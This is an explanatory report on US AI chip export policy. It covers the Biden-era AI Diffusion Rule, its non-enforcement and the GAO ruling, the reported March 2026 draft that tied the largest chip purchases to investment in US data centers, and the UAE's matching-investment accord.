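# The investment condition in the March 2026 US draft rule on AI chip exports

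## AI chip export licences and the rule that came before

The United States uses export licences to control who abroad can buy the most powerful AI chips. In early March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Commerce Department officials had drafted a rule requiring licences for almost every foreign sale. For the largest purchases, the draft tied approval to foreign investment in American AI data centers. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, which became known through a notice on a government website, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The licensing system dates from 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to keep AI capacity in the United States through a worldwide licensing rule, which used caps instead of an investment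 condition.

### Chips, licences and diversion

An AI chip is a processor, such as those made by Nvidia and AMD, built to train and run AI models in data centers. These chips do many simple arithmetic operations very quickly and in parallel. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) stresses that this also makes them useful outside AI, for graphics, optimization problems and the analysis of large data sets.

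Training a model means feeding it large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs become useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) estimates that training an advanced model takes thousands of chips running together for several months or more. Data center companies therefore buy chips by the thousand, and a government that controls the supply has considerable influence over where the largest models can be trained.

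The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes export rules and issues licences. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act authorizes the president to regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, mainly through Commerce, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). BIS keeps a list of controlled items and can require an export licence for any of them. A licence is US government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer, often with conditions. BIS can also require one when a foreign owner sends the item to another country (a "reexport") or hands it to someone else in the same country. Some chips made abroad fall under the same rules because their makers use American technology.

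BIS publishes in advance how it will treat licence applications. An exporter can expect approval under a presumption of approval unless there is a problem with the deal, and should generally expect refusal under a presumption of denial. For transactions it considers low-risk, BIS writes licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying if the sale meets certain terms.

Many of these rules exist to prevent diversion, which is when exported chips, or access to them, are passed on to a country or firm that is not allowed to buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, citing public reporting, noted that Chinese companies have used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips. Diversion can also happen without moving a chip, because a data center in a third country can rent out its computing power over the internet.

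BIS began requiring licences for advanced chip exports to China in October 2022, reasoning that even a small number of these chips could help the Chinese military and security services. A year later it extended the requirement to more groups of countries, and to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever they did business. The added countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, and other states in the Persian Gulf and Central Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A Bloomberg report, also carried by The Edge Singapore, counted more than 40 restricted countries across the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Buyers elsewhere generally did not need a US licence.

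Smugglers can get around controls on particular countries by moving chips through countries the controls don't cover. BIS extended the controls to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because it worried about diversion to China, and smuggling then turned up in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment expected smuggling to move again, perhaps to India or Latin America, if BIS restricted Southeast Asia too.

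### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions and allowances that depended on where the buyer was. It also imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models for the first time. Exporters had until 15 May to comply.

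BIS sorted the world into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany and France. Companies from these countries could generally keep buying chips without a licence for use within the tier, once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. One condition barred them from renting firms from outside the tier enough computing power to train a top AI model, unless BIS agreed.

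The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, about two dozen places including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its strict existing controls on them. Brookings counted some 150 countries in the middle tier, and most of the rule's complexity concerned them.

BIS set the limits for this middle tier in "total processing performance" (TPP), a score for computing power, so a faster chip used up more of an allowance than a slower one. Commentators usually converted the limits into numbers of Nvidia H100s, a data center chip widely used at the time, counting each as a little under 16,000 TPP.

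| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country | 790 million in total through 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after assurances from the country's government | Up to 1.58 billion in total through 2027 | 100,000 |
| One approved data center operator, in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

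The TPP limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Carnegie Endowment gives the H100 equivalents for small orders and the ordinary country cap, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the figure of roughly 100,000. The numbers for approved operators use the same conversion.

BIS would review applications for ordinary licences with a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap, and under a policy of denial after that. A government could raise its country's cap by as much as 100 percent by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips in line with US national security interests. These government-to-government security assurances were the closest thing in the rule to a bargain between states.

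Operators wanting to build on a larger scale could apply for approval as a "validated end user" through a long application and a review by several government departments. Approved operators' allowances did not count against the country cap. BIS set the schedule so that a single operator's cluster in any middle-tier country would stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind the size it thought necessary for training the most advanced models.

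Companies from the top tier, including the big American cloud providers, had access to a broader approval. It let them build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier without a fresh licence each time, subject to limits on how they spread their computing power:

- No more than 25 percent of it could stand outside the top tier.
- No more than 7 percent could stand in any one country outside that tier.
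- Companies with headquarters in the United States had to keep at least half of it at home.

An American provider that owned the equivalent of one million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with at most 70,000 of those in any one country there, such as India or the United Arab Emirates. To put more in either of those two countries, it first had to add capacity in the United States or an allied country.

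### Keeping capacity at home by ceiling and location

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule was meant to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while American AI spread more widely (Bureau of Industry and Security press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

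The requirement to keep half at home meant that an American cloud company needed at least one unit of computing power in the United States for every unit it installed abroad. This somewhat resembled matching investment, in which a country invests more in the United States the more chips it receives or the more it builds in its own country. But the requirement applied to the American company and governed where it located its own chips. A foreign buyer could get a licence, and a foreign government could get its country's cap doubled, without investing anything in an American data center.

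BIS still had bargaining power under the rule. The Carnegie Endowment reads the rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American products, and holding leverage over countries that might otherwise lean towards China. In return for access to chips, Washington wanted other countries to adopt American standards and safeguards.

Critics doubted that the numbers would work. Brookings predicted that providers would concentrate on three large markets, because three countries at 7 percent each would use up 21 of the 25 percent available, and that most other middle-tier countries would struggle to get chips in quantity. It expected restricted governments to then fund supply chains without American parts, some of them with Chinese help. The Carnegie Endowment viewed the design more favourably but still thought the 7 percent limit added little security. It wanted a higher cap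 for India and top-tier status for countries such as Israel, Poland and Switzerland. The two disagree mainly about what would happen without a rule of this kind. If smuggling moves to the nearest uncontrolled country, some worldwide requirement is hard to avoid, and Brookings offers little on that point beyond a call to start again.

### Non-enforcement and the GAO decision

The Trump administration moved to scrap the rule before its compliance date. Nvidia had fought the caps since the last weeks of the Biden administration, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were lobbying for looser terms ahead of a visit by President Trump, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*. The AI developer Anthropic, by contrast, had warned against export rules that were too lenient. A BIS spokesperson told Axios that the bureau would replace the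 Biden rule with "a much simpler rule".

On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS would formalize the rescission in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and issue a replacement later, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

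The form of the replacement was undecided. Days earlier the Carnegie Endowment had sketched several possibilities, one of which was to require licences for exports to all countries and then relax the requirement, deal by deal, in return for concessions such as lower tariffs or divestment from China. It thought the government lacked the staff for this. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker a single agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and it never concluded a broader one with the United Arab Emirates.

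No replacement had taken effect by November 2025, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule. Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress or GAO.

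GAO answered on 12 May 2026 and considered the two parts of the announcement separately. It agreed with Commerce about the planned rescission. Repealing a regulation requires a rulemaking, normally with public notice and a chance to comment, and Commerce had only said that it intended to begin one, so Congress had nothing final to review.

GAO reached a different conclusion about the order to stop enforcing, finding that it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that the order, too, was preliminary and merely told the public how the department would use its discretion. GAO replied that the order applied to every exporter, took effect at once and was not part of a continuing procedure. Commerce had also cited earlier cases in which GAO let agencies change their enforcement priorities without going to Congress, including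 a 2018 Justice Department memorandum on prosecuting illegal entry. GAO answered that the Justice Department had shifted its resources while people's legal duties stayed the same, whereas Commerce was acting as though the duties no longer existed. Commerce also weakened its own case by telling GAO in a letter that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

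When the press reported the March 2026 draft, the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for AI chips was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and, in GAO's view, still legally in force. BIS was not enforcing it. GAO's decision did not change that, because GAO reports to Congress and cannot order a department to enforce a regulation. The decision did give Congress a basis for voting on the non-enforcement policy. A resolution of disapproval, if the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto, would have cancelled the policy and barred BIS from adopting substantially the same one again.

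The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule, because the government has five years to pursue a violation and no legally valid act had excused anyone from complying. A company that had relied on the press release could cite it in its defense, but that defense might not succeed.

Non-enforcement also opened a gap in the older controls. For the most powerful chips, BIS had replaced the country-by-country requirement with the worldwide one, which may explain why dropping the worldwide requirement left the older one in doubt. Commerce posted guidance to close the gap on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to a supply-chain source interviewed by Reuters, hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap by then, although the true number is uncertain. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because Commerce had already imposed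 the licence requirement on it by letter.

The legal uncertainty lasted until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier country-based licence requirements (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

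## What the March 2026 draft asked of the largest buyers

Commerce never published the draft that was meant to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, so what is known of its terms comes from two first-hand news reports, by Bloomberg and Reuters. Bloomberg Law noted that officials could still rewrite or drop the draft. Alper and Nellis (2026), in *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, reported for Reuters that officials were considering requiring foreign investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees, as a condition for exports of large numbers of chips. A fuller version of their story put the number at 200,000 chips or more.

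Both news organisations described conditions that increased with the number of chips, with investment at the highest level. They differ on whether security guarantees could replace investment and on whose chips counted towards the 200,000.

According to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026), the draft ran to 129 pages and was the sixth version BIS had written. Commerce had sent it to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews planned rules. Sending it required the signature of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The budget office had until 12 March to return the results of a review by other departments. A 26 February notice listed the rule as pending review under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation", as the Reuters reporter Freifeld later noted.

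There were six versions of the draft, so Reuters and Bloomberg may have seen different ones, which could explain some of the differences between their reports. The rule was also 129 pages long, so a term missing from the reports may still have been in the draft.

### The scale of conditions

The draft would have set requirements mainly by how many chips a buyer wanted, whereas Biden's AI Diffusion Rule set them mainly by the buyer's country. A German or Japanese company, which faced few restrictions under Biden's rule, would have had to follow the same steps as an Indian one. Alper and Nellis called this a marked departure from Biden's approach. Blacklisted countries such as Russia would have stayed cut off.

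Alper and Nellis describe no fixed national caps like those in the Biden rule. A buyer that wanted more chips would have had to meet more conditions instead of facing a cap. They also describe the administration deciding how many chips to give each country, which would still have given it control over volumes.

Bloomberg gave the thresholds in GB300s, chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, while Reuters wrote only of "chips". Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis based on the press reports, says other chips would have counted according to their computing power. On that basis, the top step would have started at more than 200,000 chips for a buyer of slower chips and at fewer for a buyer of faster future ones.

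The table below compares the two scales. The Bloomberg column lists the terms that Tom's Hardware reported at the time in *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

| Number of chips | Reuters | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Licence possibly needed; exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that stops them being linked to others | Faster approval |
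| Up to 100,000 | Government-to-government assurances | Clearance from Commerce before applying for a licence, disclosure of business activities, possible inspections |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials | The same as for 100,000 |
| Above that | Investment in US AI data centers or security guarantees | Investment in US AI infrastructure and national security assurances between governments |

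Even the smallest buyers might have needed a licence. To be exempt, an exporter such as Nvidia or AMD would have had to monitor the chips after the sale, and the buyer would have had to run software that kept them from joining other chips in a "cluster", a large group of chips working together. Because the draft's requirements depended on quantity, a buyer who needed thousands of chips for training could try to avoid the stricter ones by collecting chips in lots of 900 through several small companies. The software condition addresses this, since chips that could not link up across lots would be much less useful for training. Alper and Nellis did not report what the software was or how it would tell a permitted small group of chips from part of a forbidden large one.

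An exemption also differs from a fast approval. An exempt university or small company would not need Commerce's consent, whereas Commerce could still reject an application it handled quickly. Both accounts could be right if buyers who accepted the monitoring and the software were exempt and the rest went through the faster procedure.

Fudan University expected the exemption to come with the customer checks that BIS guidance already sets out. Exporters would have to show, for example, that the customer was in business before October 2022, where its money came from, and whether its ultimate owners had links to China or another arms-embargoed country. It also thought the monitoring might involve tracking the chips' location, as two bills introduced in Congress in May 2025 proposed. Fudan based these informed guesses on existing practice, since it was working from the same leaks as everyone else.

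Reuters reported that foreign firms seeking more than the smallest quantities, up to 100,000 chips, would have to provide government-to-government assurances. Because a company cannot give such assurances itself, it would have had to persuade its own government to make promises to Washington about security and use. Its purchase would therefore have depended on relations between the two governments.

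This step had a precedent. Alper and Nellis noted that the Trump administration had already required assurances from Saudi Arabia before letting it buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved purchases by Humain, a Saudi company, and G42, based in the United Arab Emirates. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both approvals fall well within the range up to 100,000.

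Bloomberg's scale has a single middle tier, from 1,000 to 200,000 chips. A buyer in that range would have needed clearance from Commerce before the exporter could apply for a licence. Fudan University compared this to the validated end user system and expected that applicants would have to disclose the data center's purpose, their business model, the customers renting computing power and even the architecture of the models those customers ran. The customer list would probably have mattered most to BIS, because it could reveal diversion through rented computing power. Fudan objected that a company that disclosed its customers might lose their trust, while one that refused would be unlikely to get chips.

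Both accounts include inspections. Reuters reported that installations of up to 200,000 chips could require visits from US export control officials. BIS already makes "end-use checks" to verify that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and serves the purpose given in the application. Fudan thought officials might also review a data center's operating logs. Counting the chips in a building would reveal smuggling, but an inspector would need something like the logs to learn who was using the chips remotely.

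### Investment or security guarantees, or both

Alper and Nellis reported that the largest purchases might require either investment by foreign countries in American AI data centers or security guarantees. Bloomberg reported the two requirements together. Tom's Hardware likewise lists commitments to invest "as well as" intergovernmental talks on national security assurances, and Fudan University describes two conditions that both had to be met.

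If the draft required both investment and guarantees, every buyer above the threshold had to invest, including buyers in the closest allied countries. If either was enough, a government that the US government trusted could have given guarantees without investing. A government that disliked American oversight but had plenty of capital might have preferred to invest.

The Reuters wording is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scale it reported. A firm that wanted up to 100,000 chips had to supply assurances from its government, and a firm that wanted 250,000 presumably would have had to as well, since it would be odd to require less of a larger buyer. If these assurances were the "security guarantees" required of the largest buyers, every such buyer would already have met the condition, and none would have needed to invest.

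The "or" would make sense if the largest buyers had to give stricter guarantees than other buyers. Fudan expected security assurances for projects of this size to go far beyond a formal pledge and perhaps to involve handing over sensitive information. In that case, buyers would have had a real choice between closer supervision and investment.

The "or" may also reflect the state of the discussions. Alper and Nellis wrote that officials were "considering" these requirements, and a list of ideas under consideration can use "or" between requirements that a finished rule would include together. The reporters may also have worded the sentence loosely. Reuters had not corrected the "or" when Freifeld repeated it eight days later, but that article relied on the same document.

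Bloomberg's version avoids the difficulty because assurances between governments first appear for the largest projects, along with investment, so both add to the requirements. This makes it the more coherent account of what the largest buyers faced, but it does not explain why Reuters reported that assurances were required at 100,000 chips, a detail that the Saudi precedent makes believable. A draft that required assurances starting at some lower step and added investment above 200,000 chips would fit nearly everything in the two reports except the word "or".

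### Whose chips counted towards 200,000

Reuters reported that the investment condition applied to "exports of 200,000 chips or more". Bloomberg reported that it applied to more than 200,000 GB300s owned by one company in one country. The Reuters figure could mean a single shipment, a single licence, or everything a buyer or country had received over the years. Reuters also wrote of "installations" of under 1,000 and up to 200,000 chips, and of firms that "want" up to 100,000.

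Who had to invest would have depended on whether BIS counted chips by shipment, by company or by country. A company that bought 60,000 chips a year for four years would own 240,000, which would put it over a threshold based on ownership in the fourth year but never over one based on single shipments. Two companies in the same country with 150,000 chips each would both stay below Bloomberg's threshold if BIS counted by company, but would together exceed it if BIS counted by country.

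Counting by company and country would also have given buyers a reason to split up their chips. An operator planning 300,000 chips could have put half of them in another country or set up a second company to own them. Export rules often count related companies as one, which would rule out the second option. The draft may have done so, but neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported such a provision.

Accounts of the company test differ as well. Bloomberg described chips owned by one company, while Tom's Hardware described clusters "operated by one entity in one country" and, in its later coverage of the withdrawal, chips "deployed by a single organization". In the data center business, the owner and the user are often different companies. If only ownership counted, an AI developer could rent 100,000 chips from each of three owners and train on 300,000 without anyone having to invest. A test based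 on operation might cover that developer, depending on whether renting computing power counts as operating the chips. Regulators worried about diversion would want to know who uses the chips, but if they wanted investment they would care more about who has the capital, which is more likely to be the owner.

An American cloud company could own more than 200,000 chips in a foreign country, and it would probably be investing heavily in US data centers anyway. It is unclear from the reports whether that spending would have met the condition, or whether the host country would have had to invest in the United States because of the American company's data center.

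### The terms of the investment

Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported how much investment the draft required. Fudan University uses the phrase "matching investment", which suggests some proportion between what a buyer received and what it invested in the United States. The phrase does not specify the ratio or what the investment had to match. A ratio applied to the price of the chips would require less investment than the same ratio applied to the cost of the whole data center, including its buildings, cooling and power supply. The United Arab Emirates had agreed to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spent on AI at home, but there is no report that the draft adopted this ratio.

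It is also unclear who had to invest. The early version of the Reuters story by Alper and Nellis referred to investments by "foreign firms" in its headline but to "foreign nations" in its text. The fuller version kept "foreign nations", and Freifeld later wrote of "foreign countries". Tom's Hardware wrote that the operators of the large installations had to invest. Fudan wrote in one passage that the recipient of the chips would invest and in another that countries would have to invest in the United States.

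If the obligation fell on the country, a government with a large investment fund could have met it and spared the country's companies the cost. Most governments have no such fund and would have had to raise the money from taxpayers or persuade private companies to invest, possibly companies with no interest in AI chips. If the obligation fell on the operator, far fewer buyers could have afforded it, because a company already paying for more than 200,000 chips would have needed additional capital to invest in the United States.

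The reports also differ on what the investment would go into. Reuters wrote of AI data centers, Tom's Hardware of AI infrastructure, and Fudan of the American AI sector. A power station built to supply a data center might count as AI infrastructure but not as a data center. Buying shares in an American AI developer would be an investment in the sector, but might not fund any construction. Some governments had announced large investments in the United States before the draft existed. If those counted toward the condition, it might have brought in little new money.

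The accounts of the draft include no deadline or schedule, though the order of chip deliveries and investment would have affected how much risk each side took. If the chips had been delivered first, Washington would have depended on the buyer's promise to invest. If the investment had come first, the buyer might have spent the money without being certain of a licence. Alper and Nellis did not report whether meeting the condition guaranteed approval. Data centers take a long time to build, but chips can be delivered in batches, so the two sides could have shared the risk by tying each batch to a stage of the investment.

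The consequences of breaking the pledge are equally unclear. BIS issues an export licence to the exporter, such as Nvidia, but the investor would have been a foreign company or government. If BIS had made the investment a condition of the licence, an American exporter might have been held responsible for a promise that only the buyer could keep. If the promise had been part of an agreement between governments, the US government could have refused further licences, but it would have had much less control over chips already delivered.

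The draft may have settled some of these matters in its 129 pages, or deliberately left them open for negotiation. With a published ratio, every buyer would have known what it owed, and officials would have been limited in what they could ask for. Alper and Nellis judged that the proposal would give the administration ample leverage to negotiate investments in the United States, one of President Trump's priorities. Axios reported that Trump saw chip exports as a bargaining tool in talks with other countries and would probably want some control over how much access each one received. Leaving the terms open would have given him more room to bargain.

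### Model weights

Alper and Nellis reported that the draft text they had seen did not cover exports of model weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic closely guard the weights of their best models, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

The Biden rule covered both the sale of chips and the storage of the weights of advanced AI models in foreign data centers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The March 2026 draft dealt with the chips, so a buyer that met the investment condition and received its 200,000 chips might have faced no separate export control on the American models it stored. The security assurances between governments could still have included promises to protect those models.

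Freifeld describes the draft as a replacement for the Biden rule. If it had replaced the entire rule, the controls on model weights would presumably have ended with the country caps. If it had rewritten only the chip provisions, the controls on weights would have remained in the regulations, though BIS was not enforcing them.

### The Commerce Department's post on X

Commerce responded to the reports the same day, 5 March 2026, in a post on X. It denied that it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware, which quoted the post most fully. The department described its own plans briefly, writing, "We successfully advanced exports through our historic Middle East agreements," and adding that there were "ongoing internal government discussions about formalizing that approach".

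Reuters, Axios and Tom's Hardware all quoted the post, but none of the sentences they quoted mentions investment. The reporters made the connection to investment themselves. Alper and Nellis explained that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had agreed to invest in the United States as part of their deals. Tom's Hardware wrote that officials had confirmed a plan to make large buyers invest in American AI infrastructure, which is more than the quoted words support.

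The reporters' reading is still reasonable, since investment was a prominent part of the Gulf deals and appeared in the document that Reuters had seen. But the "approach" could equally have meant negotiating access government by government, or the security terms that came with the chips. The US Commerce Department made its approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The post confirmed that officials were discussing a general version of the Gulf agreements, but it did not identify which parts they meant to keep.

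The draft would have formalized the Gulf approach but also changed it, by requiring investment only for much larger purchases. The approvals for G42 and Humain covered up to 35,000 chips each, less than a fifth of the number at which the draft's investment condition began. Yet the licences for exports to the United Arab Emirates already carried an investment requirement, according to Tom's Hardware. Under the draft as reported, a new buyer of 35,000 chips would have needed assurances from its government or clearance from Commerce, but would not have had to invest in the United States.

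## The United Arab Emirates: chips matched by investment

The investment requirement in the Emirati licences came from an accord that the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Under the accord, the UAE would get far more AI chips than Biden's rule would have allowed and would make matching investments in American data centers. Until July 2026, the Commerce Department could enforce the investment commitment through individual export licences. The department then dropped the licence requirement for the main buyers, though the UAE still promises to invest.

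### The May 2025 accord

The UAE made its largest promise two months before the accord. In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, travelled to Washington, partly to press for easier access to Nvidia chips. After the visit the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing, according to a White House statement archived by the American Presidency Project. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) wrote for Bloomberg that the pledge had helped the UAE's case for buying more chips, in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*.

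Holland and Maccioni noted in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*, for Reuters, that the White House did not outline how the investments would reach $1.4 trillion. Some of the deals the White House listed were already public, and only an aluminium smelter looked entirely new. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, whereas the UAE held a total of $35 billion in direct investment in the United States in 2023, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Direct investment means owning a business or a stake large enough to influence it, so this figure excludes smaller holdings of shares and bonds.

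The May accord centered on a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that could draw 5 gigawatts of electricity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The campus would cover ten square miles and start with one gigawatt, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, would build it. American companies would operate the data centers and sell cloud services from them across the region.

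The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE. G42 would get a fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, and American companies building data centers in the country would get the rest. Hawkins and colleagues, writing during the talks, reported that the arrangement would run through 2027. Over that period G42 could buy computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what Biden's rule would have allowed the company.

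These quantities come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The two governments' joint statement, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long and gives no number of chips or ratio of investment. In it, the governments agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The White House was more specific about the match, announcing that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE".

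The published security terms were just as brief. The UAE promised to prevent diversion, align its national security regulations further with American ones, and work with Washington to check who used the computing power. Some Trump administration officials thought the accord's security conditions were not detailed enough, according to *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. Representative John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House committee on China, had called for "verifiable guardrails" before any deal went ahead, because of G42's past ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei.

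David Sacks, the White House AI adviser central to the talks, answered that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. The planned four-to-one split supports this. But critics also worried that Chinese companies would use the chips over the internet, and an American owner can rent computing power to the wrong customer as easily as an Emirati one can. Customer checks therefore mattered more for this risk than the owner's nationality, and the two governments had still to work them out.

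### What the investment had to match

Published accounts differ on what the UAE's investment had to match, and therefore on how much it had to invest. The Star reported that the UAE would match the value of the chips it received, dollar for dollar. Particle News' *US drafts gatekeeper AI-chip export plan tying mega orders to US investment*, an aggregator's summary of March 2026 press coverage, described the UAE matching its spending at home with investment in American infrastructure. The White House compared the size and power of the data centers and did not mention dollars.

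To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a data center in Abu Dhabi costs $10 billion, of which $6 billion pays for chips.

| What the investment must match | Described by | What the UAE would owe in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips received | The Star | $6 billion |
| Spending in the UAE | Particle News | $10 billion |
| Size and power of the data center | White House | A data center of the same capacity, whatever it costs |

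The measures would also diverge over time, because data center operators replace their chips every few years as faster ones appear. Each replacement would create a new obligation if the UAE had to match the value of the chips, but might create none if it had to match capacity, as long as the new chips were in the same building and drew the same power.

Another difficulty is that American companies would own most of the chips. If the UAE had to match only its own spending at home, a data center that Microsoft paid for in Abu Dhabi would not increase the amount the UAE had to invest. If it had to match all chips shipped to the country, it would have to invest in proportion to Microsoft's purchases. Commerce seems to have applied the broader reading. Its first licenses covered no chips for G42, but it issued them only after the UAE had made investment plans.

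The White House wording is also generous in that it let the UAE "finance" data centers as well as build them, so a loan to an American developer might have counted. It is unclear whether an Emirati fund that paid for a tenth of a data center could claim a tenth of its capacity or all of it.

The White House's account is the only official one of the three, but The Star's comes from reporting on how Commerce issued licences. All three may loosely describe the same commitment. When the UAE renewed its promise in July 2026, BIS mentioned only "matching investments" and did not say how they would be measured.

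It is also unclear whether matching added anything to the $1.4 trillion. The White House presented the data center commitment as supporting the earlier pledge, which already covered AI infrastructure. If the same dollar counted towards both, the accord steered US investment that the UAE had already promised into data centers.

### The first licences

In October 2025, nearly five months after the announcement, BIS approved the first licences since Trump took office for Nvidia exports to the UAE, worth several billion dollars. A US official told Bloomberg that the approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount. By then some Emirati officials were frustrated with the pace. The Star reported that further licences would depend partly on how the investment plans unfolded.

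The UAE therefore had to produce a plan before the first chips could ship, but it did not have to finish spending the money. Commerce kept its leverage by approving only a small part of the total at a time. If the UAE had let its projects lapse, it would have kept the chips it had already received but risked not getting hundreds of thousands more. This gave both sides a reason to continue, at least while the UAE still wanted many more chips than it had.

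Outsiders could not check whether the investment matched the chips, because the official declined to give the exact value of either. Matching several billion dollars of chips one for one would require investment of less than one percent of the $1.4 trillion headline pledge.

Some officials thought the United States was getting too little in return. Before Trump's trip, the plan had at one point been to approve about 100,000 chips a year. The final figure was five times as high, but they saw no comparable increase in what the UAE gave, particularly on China. A dollar-for-dollar investment rule does not meet this objection, because five times as many chips would bring five times as much investment but leave the promises about China unchanged.

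Sacks replied that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", whereas Biden's had pushed countries there towards Chinese suppliers. Huawei was offering customers in the UAE a few thousand older chips and remote access to better systems in China, but had found little interest by July 2025. Sacks and others saw the offer as a reason to move quickly, while other officials concluded from its size that Huawei could not yet compete. In terms of quantity, the second group had the better case, because a few thousand older chips could not have replaced even one year of G42's share.

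The US Commerce Department did not approve G42's purchase of up to 35,000 GB300s until 19 November 2025, when it also approved Humain's. The approved number was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year foreseen for G42 in May. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as a regulatory precedent and a core part of the administration's "compute diplomacy".

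Hawkins's sources for *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* would not say what security conditions the department had attached to the approvals. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador welcomed the decision and described Emirati investments in American data centers, energy and manufacturing as part of a long-term strategy. He did not call them a condition of the approval.

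### Chips delivered and money invested

Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would power 200 megawatts of computing in Abu Dhabi, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Those 200 megawatts were the first stage of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on the new campus with the AI developer OpenAI as its main tenant. In May 2026, a year after the accord, Al Otaiba confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* does not give the number of chips. The embassy expected the first 500 megawatts, a tenth of the planned campus, to be running by the end of 2026.

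Before these chips arrived, G42 had addressed the security objection in more detail by agreeing to build a monitoring system that would show American officials, in real time, who was using the US chips in its data centers. The system uses cryptography to track each job that runs on a cluster. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February that it was voluntary and "unprecedented".

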